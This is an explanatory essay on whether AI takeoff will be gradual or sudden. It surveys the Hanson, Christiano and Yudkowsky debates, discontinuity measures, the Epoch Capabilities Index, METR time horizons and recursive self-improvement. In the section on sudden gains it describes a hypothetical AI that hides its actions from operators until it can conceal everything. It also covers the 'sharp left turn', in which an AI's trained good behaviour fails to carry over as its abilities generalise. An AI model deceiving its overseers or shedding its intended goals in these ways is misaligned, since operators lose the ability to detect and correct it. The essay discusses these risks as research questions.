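# What the 2023–2025 AI benchmark record shows about gradual and sudden takeoff

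## The takeoff dispute and how a jump can be measured

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about what that period would look like. Some expected AI to improve over years or decades, with each system somewhat better than the last. Others expected a leap, perhaps within days, from systems that seem unremarkable to systems no human can match. Before 2023, little data bore directly on the question, and both sides relied on analogies to the Industrial Revolution, the evolution of the human brain and the atomic bomb. Since then, developers have released well over a hundred language models, and testers have scored them on common tests. Researchers can use that record to check at least part of what each side expected.

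The dispute matters in practice because a gradual takeoff would give people warning and a sudden one might not. Scott Alexander's history of the dispute, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), describes both cases. In a gradual takeoff, it becomes obvious that something enormous is happening before the situation is desperate. People can test systems slightly weaker than humans, see how they behave, and involve governments. But nobody is in charge, because the outcome depends on the usual competition among states and firms. In a sudden takeoff, conventional opinion may still put powerful AI thirty years away just before it arrives. Researchers would then need their control methods ready in advance, without trial and error, and whoever had the first such system would determine what happened next. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff therefore has reason to work on policy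 and institutions, while someone who expects a sudden one has reason to start now on getting the technical details right.

### From 2008 to 2021

The classic version of the dispute is a 2008 blog debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Hanson thought AI would arrive the way industry did, with inventions making further inventions possible over decades and no single moment at which the revolution happened. (He also thought the first such AIs would be uploaded human brains, a part of his view that has held up poorly.) Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had built something like a human mind, more computing power and the AI's own contributions would carry it to superintelligence in anything from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting. The process in which AI systems do the research that makes the next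 AI systems better is called *recursive self-improvement*.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He defined a "slow" takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Even that would be much faster than current growth, which doubles output in about 25 years. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

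In late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky debated whether takeoff would be gradual or sudden in several blog posts and chat logs. Much of the debate was about whether important inventions have slightly worse predecessors. Christiano argued that anyone who can build a remarkable thing this year could probably have built a somewhat less remarkable version last year, and that the earlier version would already have changed a good deal. Yudkowsky replied that some inventions, such as the atomic bomb, had no slightly weaker version before them.

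### Three questions under two words

"Slow" and "fast" are poor labels for this disagreement because people use them to answer at least three questions: when powerful AI will arrive, how steeply ability will rise, and whether the rise will depart from its own trend. The answers can come in almost any combination. For example, one person may expect little progress until 2060 and then a leap, while another may expect very steep progress to produce superhuman systems by 2028 without a leap.

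For the third question, progress is *continuous* when each advance stays close to the earlier trend, however steep that trend is. A *discontinuity* is an advance well above the earlier trend.

A recent case shows how easily these questions are confused. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Many readers moved their forecasts earlier. But Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treated timing and steepness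 separately. He became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. A doubled rate also doesn't show, by itself, whether any one model stood far above the trend at the time.

Three invented technologies, each with one score a year, show how steepness and continuity come apart.

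| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep, no jump | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| Shallow, one jump | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 19 | 20 |
| Shallow, then steeper | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |

The top row doubles every year. Anyone who had noticed this by year 3 could have predicted the remaining scores, so the progress is continuous, even though it may be alarming. The middle row gains one point a year, jumps six points in a single year, and then returns to its old pace. This is a *level shift*, a one-time step up, even though the row ends at a score the top row reached in year 2. The bottom row shows a *slope change*, a lasting change in the yearly rate.

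Continuous progress, like the curve in the top row, can still take people by surprise. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a third-tier journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society, though each takes a year and the rate of progress is the same. Anyone who fears being caught unprepared therefore has reason to care about steepness as well as jumps.

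### A yardstick in years

To say how large a jump is, one can ask how many years early it came:

**jump, in years of progress = (new score − score the trend predicted) ÷ previous yearly rate**

In the middle row, the score in year 5 was 19, five points above the 14 that the trend predicted. The previous rate was one point a year, so the jump is worth five years of progress. The same five points would have been negligible in a technology that gained a hundred points a year. Measuring jumps in years is attractive because it puts bridges, bombs and chess programs on one scale.

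The measure also has two weaknesses. First, the result depends on the shape the observer assumes for the trend. If the observer reads the top row as doublings, every score falls on the trend and the jump is zero. If the observer instead draws a straight line through the last two scores, the prediction for year 5 is 120, the previous rate is 40 a year, and the new score appears to be a year early, as does every score after it. Second, a change in slope has no single size in years. In the bottom row, the year 5 score is two years ahead of the old line and the year 6 score is four years ahead. The lead grows as long as the observer keeps using the old line and disappears once the observer accepts the new rate.

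The measure comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a survey of technological history that the small research group began in 2015 and last substantially updated in 2020. The survey expresses the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In its example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, but it has now reached 800. The trend predicted 610, so the excess is 190 units, a jump of 95 years at two units a year.

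AI Impacts defined a substantial discontinuity as at least ten years of progress arriving on one occasion. It classed discontinuities of ten to a hundred years as moderate and those of a hundred or more as large. It called a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to put the new point outside any plausible continuation of it, which it judged case by case. Of the 38 trends it examined, 20 contained at least one substantial discontinuity and 15 a large one, but only ten events in the history it covered produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust. Because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities, these figures are not base rates. The share of trends with a large and robust discontinuity, 32%, is at best an upper limit for technology in general.

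*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) goes through the ten events one at a time and shows where jumps can come from. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as strong as TNT. They relied on a newly discovered physical process with a threshold, since a chain reaction needs a critical mass. The jump in transatlantic crossing speed, set by the first non-stop flight in 1919, had a different cause. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. Once steady progress in range made that possible, the accumulated gains in speed entered the record all at once, and the crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner's.

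Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Trends in particular features of products, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 discontinuities each on average, compared with 0.7 for other measures. One might therefore expect a narrow test of AI to show more discontinuities than a broad one.

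The two AI trends in the survey were smooth. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess program never jumped ahead of its trend by more than ten years' worth of progress, though Grace remarks that one point in 2008, four years ahead, stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet image recognition contest and is often credited with starting the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of its trend, which covered just two years.

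The measured size of a jump can depend more on the trend an analyst fits to earlier data than on the event itself. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in warship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which fits the warship data better.

Ten years of progress is a very high bar for a young field that moves quickly. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt used a lower one, defining a huge jump as at least two years of *overall AI progress*, perhaps equal to a 400-fold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms). He thought such a jump was plausible but unlikely, with about a 10% chance of it happening before AI can fully automate AI research. AI Impacts applied its ten-year bar to one metric at a time,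 whereas Greenblatt's bar applies to AI as a whole, so using it requires some measure of overall progress.

### What there is to measure

The evidence comes from *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so that different models can be compared. Most scores are percentages, so a benchmark can show little further progress once models score close to 100%. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, and 1% on a mock version of the AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. GSM8K had little room left to measure improvement, and the mock AIME was still too hard to measure much. By August 2025, GPT-5 scored around 90% on the mock AIME but only about a quarter on FrontierMath, a collection of much harder problems that still left room to measure progress.

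A benchmark *saturates* when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, this tends to happen within one to three years. This makes jumps hard to identify. A test that lasts two years provides little of a trend to compare a jump against, and a rapid rise from 5% to 90% may reflect only the range of ability to which the test is sensitive.

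Epoch AI's remedy is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which uses a statistical model to combine results from many benchmarks, 41 by Epoch's count, into a single score for an AI model's ability. Because many AI models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, Epoch can work out which benchmarks are harder and join the short-lived ones into one long scale. Epoch compares the index to an IQ test. It set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and a ten-point difference should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

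Both thresholds can be converted to ECI points. Epoch found in September 2026 that the *frontier*, the best score reached by any released model up to a given date, had risen by 6 points a year among models without special training in reasoning, and by 14 a year among the reasoning models that began to appear in September 2024. At the older rate, a two-year jump is 12 points and a ten-year jump is 60. At the newer rate, they are 28 and 140. The entire rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was about 36 points. To meet AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, a single model would have had to gain more than the whole field gained in that period, so the absence of such a jump is only weak evidence for gradualism. A real model might meet Greenblatt's two-year threshold, but a jump that small is harder to distinguish from measurement error. The 90% interval around GPT-4's score runs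 from about 121 to 130, a width of 9 points, compared with 12 for a two-year jump at the older rate.

The other broad measure is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, most of them in software, and gave the same tasks to models. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a human needs, and the horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. The model o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

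The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it keeps up to date, METR likens its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer with little knowledge of the project could do in that time, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, with success criteria that a computer can check. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

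Doublings of a time horizon do not all represent the same amount of progress, even though its units seem more natural than percentages. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A modest gain in ability over the easier range can produce a very large jump in a model's measured horizon.

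## The case for continuous progress, as made before 2023

The gradualists worked out their case before the ECI or the time horizon existed. Christiano stated his in terms of world economic output, which he treated as an indicator of whatever else powerful AI would change, including military strength.

Christiano adopted Hanson's comparison with industry but not his picture of AI. Hanson had expected many specialised systems, and Yudkowsky cited general ones such as GPT-3 as evidence against this view. Christiano's case is compatible with a single general method, provided that the method works badly before it works well.

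### A definition in terms of output

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, predicted that world output would finish doubling over a four-year period, growing about 19% a year, before the first one-year doubling started. Without the condition that the four-year doubling finish first, the prediction would be trivial, because a growing economy that doubles in one year has also at least doubled over the four years ending with that year. He expected AI that could raise growth to perhaps 50% a year to come years before AI that could raise it to 100%.

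A slow takeoff in this sense can still be very fast, as the arithmetic in *a slow takeoff might still look fast* shows. Suppose that AI can replace human workers perfectly, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The table fixes human output at 100 and adds a second case in which AI output quadruples.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
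|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output, AI tripling | 101 | 104 | 111 | 133 | 200 | 400 |
| World output, AI quadrupling | 100 | 101 | 103 | 113 | 150 | 300 |

When AI output triples, world output almost exactly doubles over the first four years, and a little ordinary human growth makes up the difference. It then doubles again in a single year, so this is a slow takeoff. When AI output quadruples, world output has risen by only half before it doubles in a year, so this is a fast one. Yet AI output follows a perfectly smooth exponential in both cases. Christiano's definition separates steep paths from steeper ones, and someone could accept everything he believed about continuity and still expect a fast takeoff. (In a later model from the funder Open Philanthropy, AI goes from being able to automate a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years.)

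Christiano was not certain of a slow takeoff either. In late 2021 he gave a fast takeoff, by this definition, about a 30% chance, and he gave 10 to 20% to the more abrupt kind that Yudkowsky had in mind. He said he had set the threshold so that a fast takeoff would break all quantitative precedent, but AI Impacts had found two periods, around the agricultural revolution, in which world output doubled without first doubling over a span four times as long. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote up the search, also describes a near miss, in which output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but not in the 1,200 years before. He did not count it because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and then fallen. Estimates for such distant periods are rough, and Christiano suspected that revised ones would show less abrupt growth, but he conceded the error.

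### Why a weaker version should come first

The argument for expecting a slow takeoff rests on two premises. The first is that an extremely intelligent AI will probably have a slightly less intelligent predecessor, because the worse version is easier to build. The second is that this predecessor would already bring almost as much economic growth and military power as its successor. Both premises are necessary. If the weaker AI existed but made little difference, the world would look ordinary until the stronger one arrived.

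Christiano argued that the prospect of profit would lead someone to build an AI that could transform the world before anyone built one that could take it over. If a company can raise enough money to train the more powerful AI, then six months earlier someone could have trained the transformative one for half as much and made enormous profits in the meantime. The same reasoning applies to a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. A rival could have spent less, earlier, on a smaller military advantage and used it before the leader was ready.

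Christiano extended the argument to recursive self-improvement, which many people who expect a sudden takeoff rely on. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay at length that September, after Yudkowsky had gone through it passage by passage. Christiano argued that if some AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, an AI built years earlier could have done it in a month, so the earlier AI would have got there first.

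Christiano gave a more detailed picture in another conversation that month, with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. In his picture, the output of AI systems doubles about once a year while humans do most of the research. AI becomes the main source of progress only when it improves AI about as fast as humans do, and the next doublings then take six months and three months. The trend bends sharply upward at that point, which is a slope change but not a level shift.

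In the same essay, Christiano made a similar argument against those who expect a leap when AI first acquires generality, the ability to learn almost any task. He reasoned that if generality is so valuable, developers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it early, so the first general systems will be weak.

Yudkowsky was willing to accept that powerful AI would have predecessors. His main objection was to the idea that they would matter much. He thought that a technology that is 95% complete may have almost no effect on the world, and that regulation and slow adoption would hold back most of what a weaker AI could do. The two disagreed most on this point. Benchmarks are poorly suited to settling it because they measure what a model can do, and the disagreement is about how those abilities would affect the world.

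### Crowded fields

All of this assumes that somebody builds the weaker version promptly. Christiano thought somebody would, because AI would be a crowded field by then. When he and Yudkowsky resumed their discussion in November 2021, he summarized his reasoning in two rules (Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021). If many people are working on a problem and making steady progress, giant jumps are surprising and account for less than half of the total progress. If a problem is worth a lot of money, many people will generally be working on it. He said this was what typically happens, and therefore what he expected for AI.

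The reasoning behind the rules is that a well-funded newcomer to a neglected field can make a dozen easy improvements at once, whereas in a crowded field competitors have already made them. Progress in a crowded field therefore comes from many small improvements, and their sum is fairly predictable even though each one is not. Christiano guessed in 2021 that the world spent around $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and he expected the figure to reach trillions before takeoff. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending leapt from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

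It is hard, though, to decide what counts as a field. Before the Wright brothers, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships are included. Someone who draws the boundary afterwards can explain away any jump by saying it came from a neglected field. Yudkowsky pressed this point, suggesting that the world might spend a trillion dollars on AI while the decisive prototype came from an unfashionable branch that had received little of the money.

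Christiano agreed that his view depended on this not happening. He ranked several areas from least to most competitive: learning Atari games with very little practice, language modelling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modelling in 2021 and computer vision in 2021. He expected anything close to transforming the world to attract far more competition than any of these. This makes his view much easier to test. Companies have since put far more money into language models than they had in 2021, so a gradualist can't explain away a large jump in those models by saying the field was neglected.

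### AlphaGo, GPT-3 and a small test

The first version of AlphaGo to beat a professional Go player was close to the trend set by earlier programs, though AlphaGo looks like a clear counterexample to continuous progress. Google's AI lab DeepMind built the program, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. According to Christiano and colleagues, Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980, a stone being a step in playing strength worth roughly 230 points on the Elo rating scale. The best programs of 2012 played like strong amateurs. The AlphaGo version that first beat a professional came about four years later and was four or five stones stronger, and Christiano attributed one of those stones to extra computing power.

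DeepMind's next major version, AlphaGo Zero, made a larger gain of about eight stones. Christiano at first estimated that it was five or six years ahead of schedule, then recalculated using Elo points. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so it represented 16 years of progress in about five. This put it 11 years ahead of schedule, which he revised to about ten after allowing for better hardware and for a rating method that exaggerates differences at the top.

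Christiano's own estimate of ten years exactly meets AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial discontinuity, so it makes AlphaGo a jump. He denied that this counted against his view, because hardly anyone had invested in Go before and a large laboratory with a large budget had broken records that individual programmers used to set. Yudkowsky suspected hindsight, wondering whether somebody had chosen stones as the unit because they made past progress look orderly, and he asked whether Christiano had predicted AlphaGo at the time. Christiano could answer the first charge, since his graph of Go progress dated from 2014. The second is harder to answer, because an explanation offered only after the event is worth much less than a forecast, even when it is right.

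He found GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, easier to explain. He estimated that it had cost about 100 times as much as GPT-2, and he thought such models improved smoothly with scale. He doubted that even the transformer, the network design GPT-3 uses, would stand out on a graph of translation quality over time. He thought the older design, with similar refinements, was behind by only about a factor of three.

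During the November conversation, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about a new program, EfficientZero, which had learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames of play. DeepMind had used 200 million frames to train the more efficient version of an earlier program, MuZero, which replayed past frames. Yudkowsky first thought the new result might straightforwardly falsify Christiano's view. An outside estimate then put the real improvement at about fourfold. Christiano reckoned that the two previous improvements had been about fourfold and twofold, which made this one unremarkable. He also guessed that DeepMind had not been trying hard on this test, and DeepMind published similar results almost immediately. Yudkowsky conceded the point. The benchmark was minor, but Christiano had committed himself before the facts were known, which he had not shown he had done for AlphaGo.

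### What natural selection was optimising

Human evolution fits the gradual view worse than any other precedent. Chimpanzees have brains broadly like ours but far less than a tenth of our effect on the planet. If AI followed the same pattern, a chimpanzee-level system would be nearly useless and its successor would take over.

Christiano replied that natural selection favours whatever helps an animal reproduce in its present surroundings. It did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, and the ability to do science or build machines was close to an accidental by-product. A process that steadily improves one quantity can abruptly change others that it does not optimise. AI developers, by contrast, work directly on usefulness. They would train a chimpanzee-level AI to be as useful as possible, and the result would be very different from a chimpanzee.

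He also doubted that anything very special had happened between chimpanzees and humans. He thought the difference was mostly one of brain size, which had been growing at an accelerating rate in both primates and birds long before humans appeared. He conceded that humans did win outright, with their nearest competitors tens of millions of years behind, and that this looked more like Yudkowsky's expectation than his own. But other species could not copy human brains or pool their resources to catch up, whereas companies can raise money together and hire many people to work on similar projects.

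If the argument works, it removes a reason to expect a jump but does not give a reason to expect smooth progress. Yudkowsky answered that evolution got from apes to humans with a modest number of genetic changes, so some modest changes to a mind must bring very large gains in ability. AI developers might find such a change too, whatever evolution was selecting for.

### The predictions

The table lists what Christiano's side committed itself to before 2023, in forms that later events could contradict.

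| Prediction | What would count against it | Can benchmarks test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance improves smoothly on tasks that many people work on | A frontier model far above the earlier trend | Yes |
| AI moves slowly through the human range on many tasks | A leap from far below competent people to far above the best | Yes, where people of varying skill have taken the same test |
| Large jumps happen mainly in neglected fields | A large jump where several well-funded teams were competing | Only together with figures on spending and staff |
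| AI speeds up AI research gradually, over years | AI that goes from little help to doing all the research at once | Partly, since scores show ability but not the resulting speed-up |
| Investment in AI grows rapidly well before takeoff | Takeoff while spending is still modest | No |
| AI profits come mostly from areas that were already profitable | A huge new source of income from an area that few had invested in | No |
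| World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | A one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it | No |

Several of the economic predictions came with numbers. Christiano expected Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model of 2021, to ramp up quickly to less than $10 million a year in revenue and then to double annually. More generally, he expected poor coding assistants, then slightly less poor ones, and eventually assistants that made programming much faster. He also predicted that the chipmaker Nvidia would lose the tenfold markup he thought it charged. Investors' and companies' accounts can check these claims, and benchmarks can't. (The two men also gave different odds on how soon AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.)

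Benchmarks bear most directly on the first two rows, where Yudkowsky made no firm prediction contrary to Christiano's. He thought trends might hold or break, and he expected the important break to come late. A smooth record therefore favours Christiano, who predicted one, but less strongly than if Yudkowsky had forecast jumps every year.

A sudden gain on a benchmark may partly reflect when a model was released. Christiano expected the usefulness of AI to rise smoothly, while the size of each public step would depend on arbitrary decisions about release timing. If a company improves a system for 18 months and releases it once, outsiders see one large gain where its staff saw many small ones.

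## The case for sudden capability gains, as made before 2023

Yudkowsky's general claim was that a small change in an AI's design can greatly change its abilities, and that a small change in its abilities can greatly change its effect on the world. He did not rest this case on any single story of how a sudden takeoff would happen. In 2021 he complained that whenever he sketched one, people took it for the foundation of his view and thought they had answered him once they found a flaw in it.

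Yudkowsky illustrated the second half of that claim with an imagined AI whose aims its operators would not accept. If it could hide only 95% of what it was doing, they would catch it, so it would not act until it could hide everything. Its skill at concealment might improve quite smoothly, but the operators would see nothing until a catastrophe happened.

Yudkowsky and those who shared his view thought a small change in design could greatly change an AI's abilities through any of four mechanisms. These can operate together, but each would make the period before the jump look different.

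### The chimpanzee precedent

Christiano answered the chimpanzee example by saying that natural selection was not trying to make chimpanzees useful. That answer does not address the point Yudkowsky cared about most, which was how far human abilities extended beyond what selection had shaped them for. Selection shaped human brains for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, but the same brains could also do nuclear physics and metallurgy, which no ancestor had practised. Yudkowsky therefore thought a modest change to an AI might bring many new abilities at once.

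Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also argued from the timing of human evolution that intelligence did not become exponentially harder to improve. If it had, each step should have taken far longer than the one before. But the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from the smaller-brained *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admitted that this was a drastic simplification.

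It is less clear that a change of design made the difference. When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky argued about this in September 2021, Christiano attributed most of the gap to brain size. Yudkowsky replied that elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours. He added that if larger brains were reliably an advantage, large dinosaurs should have evolved them first, because the extra tissue would have been a relatively small burden for a big animal. Cotra pointed out that this was evidence for better algorithms somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, not for a major innovation between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his model did not require the latter in the same way.

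That concession weakens the precedent. If the difference is mostly size, it resembles training a larger model, which developers can do in steps. Yudkowsky himself accepted that intelligence would be less frightening if evolution had simply added more of the same, with predictable returns.

An observer would notice little before a jump of this kind. Yudkowsky suggested that someone judging hominids by their impact 20,000 years ago would have said that they could eat only what their niche offered and that their handaxes were no match for wasp stings. Christiano thought the signs were clear by then because culture was already accelerating. On his reading, there were tens of thousands of years of warning, which is short only on an evolutionary timescale.

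### Self-improvement past a threshold

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a still better one, and so on. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky framed it as a question about returns, meaning how much more ability an AI gains when it uses its ability to improve itself. He illustrated the possible answers with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942.

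In such a pile, each neutron leads on average to *k* more. The same sum can be applied to improvements in AI. If each improvement makes possible *k* others of equal size, then one initial improvement eventually produces a total of

**1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k), as long as k is below 1**

| k | Total improvements from the first one |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
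| 1 or more | No limit |

Raising *k* from 0.999 to 1.001 is a tiny change, but it removes the limit on how far the neutron level can rise. Fermi's team approached the threshold by pulling out a neutron-absorbing rod a little at a time. After each pull the neutron level rose and then settled, until the last pull, when it kept rising. Anyone who had only the earlier readings would have expected it to settle again. Fermi knew it would keep rising because he understood how the atoms behaved and had calculated where the threshold lay, but nobody can yet do that calculation for AI.

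How fast growth is past the threshold also depends on how long each round takes. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output only every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached the same *k*, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI's rounds would be slow if it had to wait for new chip factories, and fast if it could rewrite its own software or get more servers.

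Yudkowsky allowed that self-improvement might fizzle out. Chess programs, for example, need exponentially more computing power for linear gains in rating. Returns might also stay close to the threshold, as they have in the world economy, producing something like Hanson's gradual acceleration. He still expected an explosion because humans have never been able to use the gains from agriculture or science to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could make the equivalent changes to itself.

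One objection is that self-improvement should become noticeably more productive before *k* reaches 1, since the total in the table rises from 10 to 1,000 on the way there. How much warning this gives depends on how quickly *k* rises, and Yudkowsky thought it would rise quickly. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is almost no time in evolutionary terms. By analogy, he suggested that AI mediocre at self-improvement might come only a month before AI that is great at it.

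Christiano preferred to ask how long an AI, left to itself, would need to reach superintelligence, and guessed that this time might halve every year. Cotra used his question to locate his disagreement with Yudkowsky. For a weak enough system the time is infinite, and Yudkowsky doubted that GPT-3 would get there even with a billion times longer to think. Christiano expected the first system that could get there to need a long time, while Yudkowsky expected it to need a fairly short one. But Yudkowsky also accepted that AI could take anywhere from two hours to a couple of years to go from below human ability to above it, and the upper end of that range was roughly Christiano's own view.

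In the 2013 report's example of an intelligence explosion, the AI solves protein structure prediction only after it has greatly improved itself. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved that problem in 2020 without improving itself. Yudkowsky counted AlphaFold 2 as evidence for his view because its performance shocked people in the field, but it also showed that an ability he had placed after the threshold could arrive before it.

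### A missing idea

Today's computers may already be powerful enough to run a far better AI than anyone has built, if someone finds the right algorithm. Whoever found it could use all the hardware that companies had bought for older methods, so capabilities could jump without a sharp increase in spending. Yudkowsky did not expect developers to reach human-level AI by enlarging existing networks, an approach he called "Stack More Layers". When he resumed the discussion with Christiano and Cotra later that week, he said human-level AI would take at least one more big insight, and perhaps two to four.

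Yudkowsky's main example of a big insight does little to support his case. It was the discovery of how to train networks with many layers without the training signal blowing up or dying out. Christiano saw the same history as an accumulation of small advances made in different places. Yudkowsky conceded that the insight had taken time to have an effect, and that most of the inventions that extended it had not produced immediate jumps.

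The transformer is a better example for his side. Christiano had guessed that the older design was only about a factor of three behind. He then checked the original paper, whose figures implied that the transformer matched earlier translation systems with about a tenth of the computation for English to French and about a hundredth for English to German. He said this surprised him and counted against his view. But he expected such gains to shrink as the field grew, and said that within a few years he would be very surprised by a clever idea worth as much as a fourfold increase in computing power.

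Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the discussion, objected that AI that helps to build better AI would already produce a wild acceleration, and that a giant leap from a secret algorithm at the same time would be a "separate, additional miracle". Rob Bensinger of MIRI doubted that history could settle the matter. He argued that whether a much better algorithm exists is a fact about computation, and that the sizes of old steamships have no bearing on it. Cotra replied that surveys such as AI Impacts' instead address how often people working hard on a technology stumble on an enormous improvement. Her reply gives a reason to think such a discovery is unlikely in any given year, but it can't rule out that a much better algorithm exists.

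If this mechanism is right, progress before the jump could look ordinary, or it could stall as existing methods stop producing gains. Christiano agreed that a stall followed by a clever idea with dramatic results would generally be evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

### Generality all at once

An AI might also master fields one at a time and then suddenly gain whatever lets people learn almost any field. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had memorised an extremely wide range of shallow patterns but lacked a deeper "core of generality". Christiano did not think such a core existed. GPT-3 did not seem to really understand what was going on, and both expected that later models would. Christiano thought more layers and perhaps a different training objective would be enough, whereas Yudkowsky thought it would take a big architectural innovation.

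Benchmarks could easily miss a jump of this kind. Yudkowsky said it would not much contradict his view if the decisive system showed no big gain on existing tasks at first. The system might instead do well on tasks few people were working on, and improve much faster on them as it grew.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, added a claim about safety in his 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem*, which introduced the phrase "sharp left turn". He expected some AI eventually to begin generalising far beyond its training, mastering fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training in them, just as humans reached the Moon without being selected for rocket engineering. At that same point, the good behaviour its developers had trained into it would fail to carry over. Soares again used evolution as a precedent, since it selected humans for passing on their genes, yet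 people use contraception. He argued that good reasoning in one field tends to support good reasoning in others, while nothing comparable draws an AI's goals towards those its developers intended.

In the essay's account, a model could improve steadily and pass its safety tests before the turn. The essay argues that ability will increase suddenly and that good behaviour will not keep up. A smooth record of benchmark scores is evidence only about the first claim.

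### Curves found afterwards

Yudkowsky thought much of the evidence for smooth progress came from choosing the curve after the event, and his phrase for this was "trend lines permit anything". If the world ended as he feared, he said, a survivor could fit a hyperbola to some chart, with the last three years included, and declare that everything had gone according to trend.

Yudkowsky's best example was Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1988 projected the growth of computing power. Moravec estimated that a humanlike mind would need ten trillion operations a second. He expected $10 million supercomputers to reach that speed before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers to reach it by 2030. Yudkowsky thought the hardware projection had held up well but was little help in predicting when AI would arrive, because that also depended on algorithms. He remembered the book as predicting human-level AI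 by about 2010. Christiano read it as predicting about 2030, which would make Moravec one of the more accurate forecasters of his time. Even after consulting the book, they disagreed about which point on the smooth hardware curve was Moravec's forecast for AI.

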